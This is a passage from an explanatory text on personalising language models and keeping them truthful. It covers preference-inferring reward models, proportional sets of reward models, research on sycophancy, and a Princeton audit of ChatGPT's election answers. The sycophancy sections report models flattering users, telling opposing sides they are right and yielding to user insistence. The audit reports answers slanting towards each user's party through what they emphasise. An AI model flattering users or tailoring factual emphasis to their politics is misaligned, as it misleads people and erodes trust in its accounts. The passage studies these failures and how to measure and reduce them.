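Users rarely state their preferences in full, so some methods infer them. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a small program called an encoder to the reward model. The encoder summarises several of a person's past choices as a short list of numbers, with an uncertainty estimate for each. The reward model takes these numbers as an extra input, as DeepMind's statement-writing system did with each person's written opinion. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model to predict people's choices, with a penalty that keeps the summary close to a standard starting point unless the choices justify moving it.

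The underlying logic is Bayes' rule. Suppose 55% of users belong to a camp that picks the expert answer over the survey of all sides 80% of the time, and the rest pick it 30% of the time. After one choice of the expert answer, the chance that a new user belongs to the first camp is

$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.8}{0.55 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.3} \approx 77\%$$

After three such choices in a row, it is about 96%. The encoder does something similar without starting from a list of camps. This allows personalisation with far less data than training a separate model for each user would need.

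The patterns the encoder learns may be hard to interpret. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a pattern which predicts choices well may not correspond to a stable value or a social group. Someone who chose three expert answers might trust experts or might just like short replies. If the model interpreted a preference for short replies as trust in experts, it would make unfounded assumptions about the user's view of authority.

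An option that takes fewer resources is to train a few reward models that together represent everyone. The method that protects the worst-off group does this before it trains a single language model. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed mathematically how fairly a small set can represent a large population. They describe each person by a ranking of the possible answers and look for $k$ rankings that preserve the population's proportions. One of their conditions is that a group who agree on their top answers and make up a share $w$ of the population must get at least $wk$ of the rankings, rounded down.

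Because each group's share of the rankings is rounded down, a group can end up with none. In the S, V, U example with two reward models, the group of 45% is entitled to 0.9 of a ranking, which rounds down to zero, so both models could rank the answers S, V, U and still meet the condition. With three reward models, the smaller group is guaranteed one ranking. A group of 10% needs ten reward models for the same guarantee, and a group of 2.5% needs 40.

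Halpern and colleagues prove that such a set always exists. A set that gives each answer a proportional number of high positions also always exists. But no method can always preserve the split on every pair of answers unless preferences have a simple structure, such as when the answers lie along a line and everyone prefers those nearer their own position. With a good set of rankings, the developer still has to ask or infer which ranking each user should get.

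### Agreeing with everyone

A model that infers people's views can flatter them by repeating those views, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that tests of pluralism can miss it. If a model tells both supporters and opponents of rent control that they are right, its answers as a whole cover both sides, but each user hears only one.

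Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found this effect in open-ended answers, where models covered fewer of the views people had expressed online once the user's belief was known. This is a serious problem for any design that both presents the range of views and personalises answers, because users who have revealed a firm opinion are the most likely to miss opposing views.

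Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to show that a view is one among several, point out conflicts with other views or with evidence, and change its position for reasons rather than because the user insists. They piloted a measure of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o with about 300 test cases in total. Both models shifted towards the user's view and gave poor reasons for doing so. The test is small, and the researchers acknowledge that people will disagree about which revisions are principled.

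Plural training data may help here. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a training method that reduced flattery on four datasets. One of them uses stories from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers had models judge the same conflict as told by each side. A flattering model tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. The new method did this least often of the methods compared, and it made the opposite error, blaming both narrators, about as often.

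So adapting to people and flattering them are at least partly separable. A model can learn what different people think without treating all of their views as correct.

### ChatGPT before the midterm elections

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested how personalisation affects the political information ChatGPT gives its users. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes their audit, which used the accounts of 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races. It ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, the last days before the midterms. Participants installed a browser extension that put the same questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, voting advice and local election news.

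Because ChatGPT words its answers differently every time, the researchers needed to ask twice under each setting to compare the effect of memory with chance variation. Two AI judges from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), without being told whether memory was on.

The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party on average. ChatGPT told users how to vote in only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice. Its sources and tone were much the same with memory on and off. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

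This effect is small, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one point, though a few users' answers could have moved far more than the average. CITP calls the results preliminary, and language-model judges may have blind spots. Turning memory off isn't a perfect baseline either, since a model can often still see the user's name and approximate location.

The direction of the difference matters more than its size. These users had told the researchers their politics, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT, and nobody asked it for a Democratic or Republican answer. It presumably picked up clues from earlier conversations. Under OpenAI's rules, hints about a user's beliefs shouldn't change the model's factual stance, and a change of emphasis arguably complies. Two neighbours could each read accurate answers about the same tariffs and come away with different impressions, without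 knowing what the other had read.

### Who sets the bounds

In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale proposed three levels of control. Governments would set limits that nobody can remove, companies would add their own, and users would adjust whatever remains. The researchers saw benefits in personalisation, including more autonomy and usefulness for people whom an average model serves badly. They also warned about polarisation, dependence and the loss of privacy.

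The scheme suits guardrails fairly well. Rules on helping to build a weapon belong at the top level, while users can decide whether to allow swearing or frank fiction. Several PRISM participants wanted this kind of control.

Deciding who should control truthfulness is harder. If users control it, someone can order a model that denies whatever they dislike. If companies control it, they may be tempted to build models that agree with users, because people enjoy agreement. A government has an interest in how a model describes that government's record, as the order on "woke AI" shows. Kazeev and Phan would put accuracy outside anyone's control, but someone still has to decide what counts as accurate.

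Market competition might help give each user a model that suits them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, analyse companies whose interests differ from their users', such as a drug manufacturer that offers doctors an AI system for choosing treatments. If companies can tailor their models to each user, and their biases combine in the right way, competition gives every user results close to those of a model built to serve them, within the limits of the information that all the companies share. If each company must offer everyone the same model, it may withhold information to stop some users from acting on it, which also keeps that information from everyone else.

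The proof unexpectedly supports personalisation by showing that it can make providers more forthcoming. But the proof assumes that users discover which model best helps them make decisions. People can notice bad restaurant tips, but someone whose chatbot has confirmed a false belief about vaccines may never find out that it was wrong, and may rate the chatbot highly.

Privacy is another problem. ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations even when users haven't asked it to remember them. A record of which authorities a person trusts would reveal much about their politics and religion, and it is harder to inspect or correct when the model has inferred it. The results from Ghate and colleagues suggest that a long profile can also be less useful than one relevant fact. A model can instead ask, "Do you want a verdict, or the arguments on each side?" and use the answer for the current question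 without storing it.

### Which preferences about truth can vary

People who asked for truthfulness disagreed about sources, presentation and doubt. A model can accommodate most of these differences as long as it doesn't tell one user that a claim is true and another that it is false.

| Preference | A variation that leaves the claims alone | A variation that changes them |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Citing clinical trials to one reader and a health agency to another | Counting only sources that agree with the reader |
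| Length | One sentence or a full page | Dropping the risks for one reader and the benefits for another |
| Uncertainty | A percentage or a plain phrase | Adding doubt only to claims the reader dislikes |
| Range of views | The verdict first, or the arguments first | Presenting weak and strong evidence as equal |
| Perspective | A persuasive essay, labelled as one | The same essay as the model's own answer |

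Choosing sources the person trusts may be the most valuable of these adaptations. Someone who distrusts the government might accept the same facts about vaccines from a published trial or a medical association abroad. This stops working if the person rejects every source that reports those facts. The model can then accurately describe what the person's trusted sources claim, but it can't endorse those claims.

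Uncertainty needs more care, because a user can legitimately choose how readily a model guesses. Suppose a right answer is worth one point to someone, a wrong answer costs them $c$ points, and "I don't know" is worth nothing. The model should answer only if its chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Someone who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one should get an answer whenever $p$, the probability that the answer is right, is above 50%. If a wrong answer is three times as bad for them as a right one is good, the threshold is 75%. When $p$ is between these thresholds, the model should guess for the first user and tell the second it doesn't know, which gives both the kind of truthfulness they asked for. This requires the model's confidence to match how often it is right, and post-training may damage that match. Each user's threshold must also be the same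 for welcome and unwelcome claims. Otherwise a model could call the climate evidence strong for one reader and uncertain for another while appearing only to respect a preference for caution.

Short answers raise the problem that the Princeton audit found, because they all leave something out and a rule against contradictions won't catch a slanted selection. A stricter rule would require even a one-sentence answer to include any fact that would probably change the reader's conclusion. The rare heart inflammation after some COVID-19 vaccines matters a great deal to a young man deciding about a dose, and less to someone writing a timeline of the pandemic. A model therefore has good reason to include different facts for users facing different decisions, but not for users from different political parties.

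An outsider can test for contradictions without settling who is right, by asking the same question from several accounts and comparing the claims in the answers. CITP did roughly this, and people could accept the method whether they trust experts or not. It can't detect an error that appears in every answer, so the outsider would also have to check answers against evidence. Slanted omissions are the hardest to check for, because someone has to judge which missing facts would have mattered.
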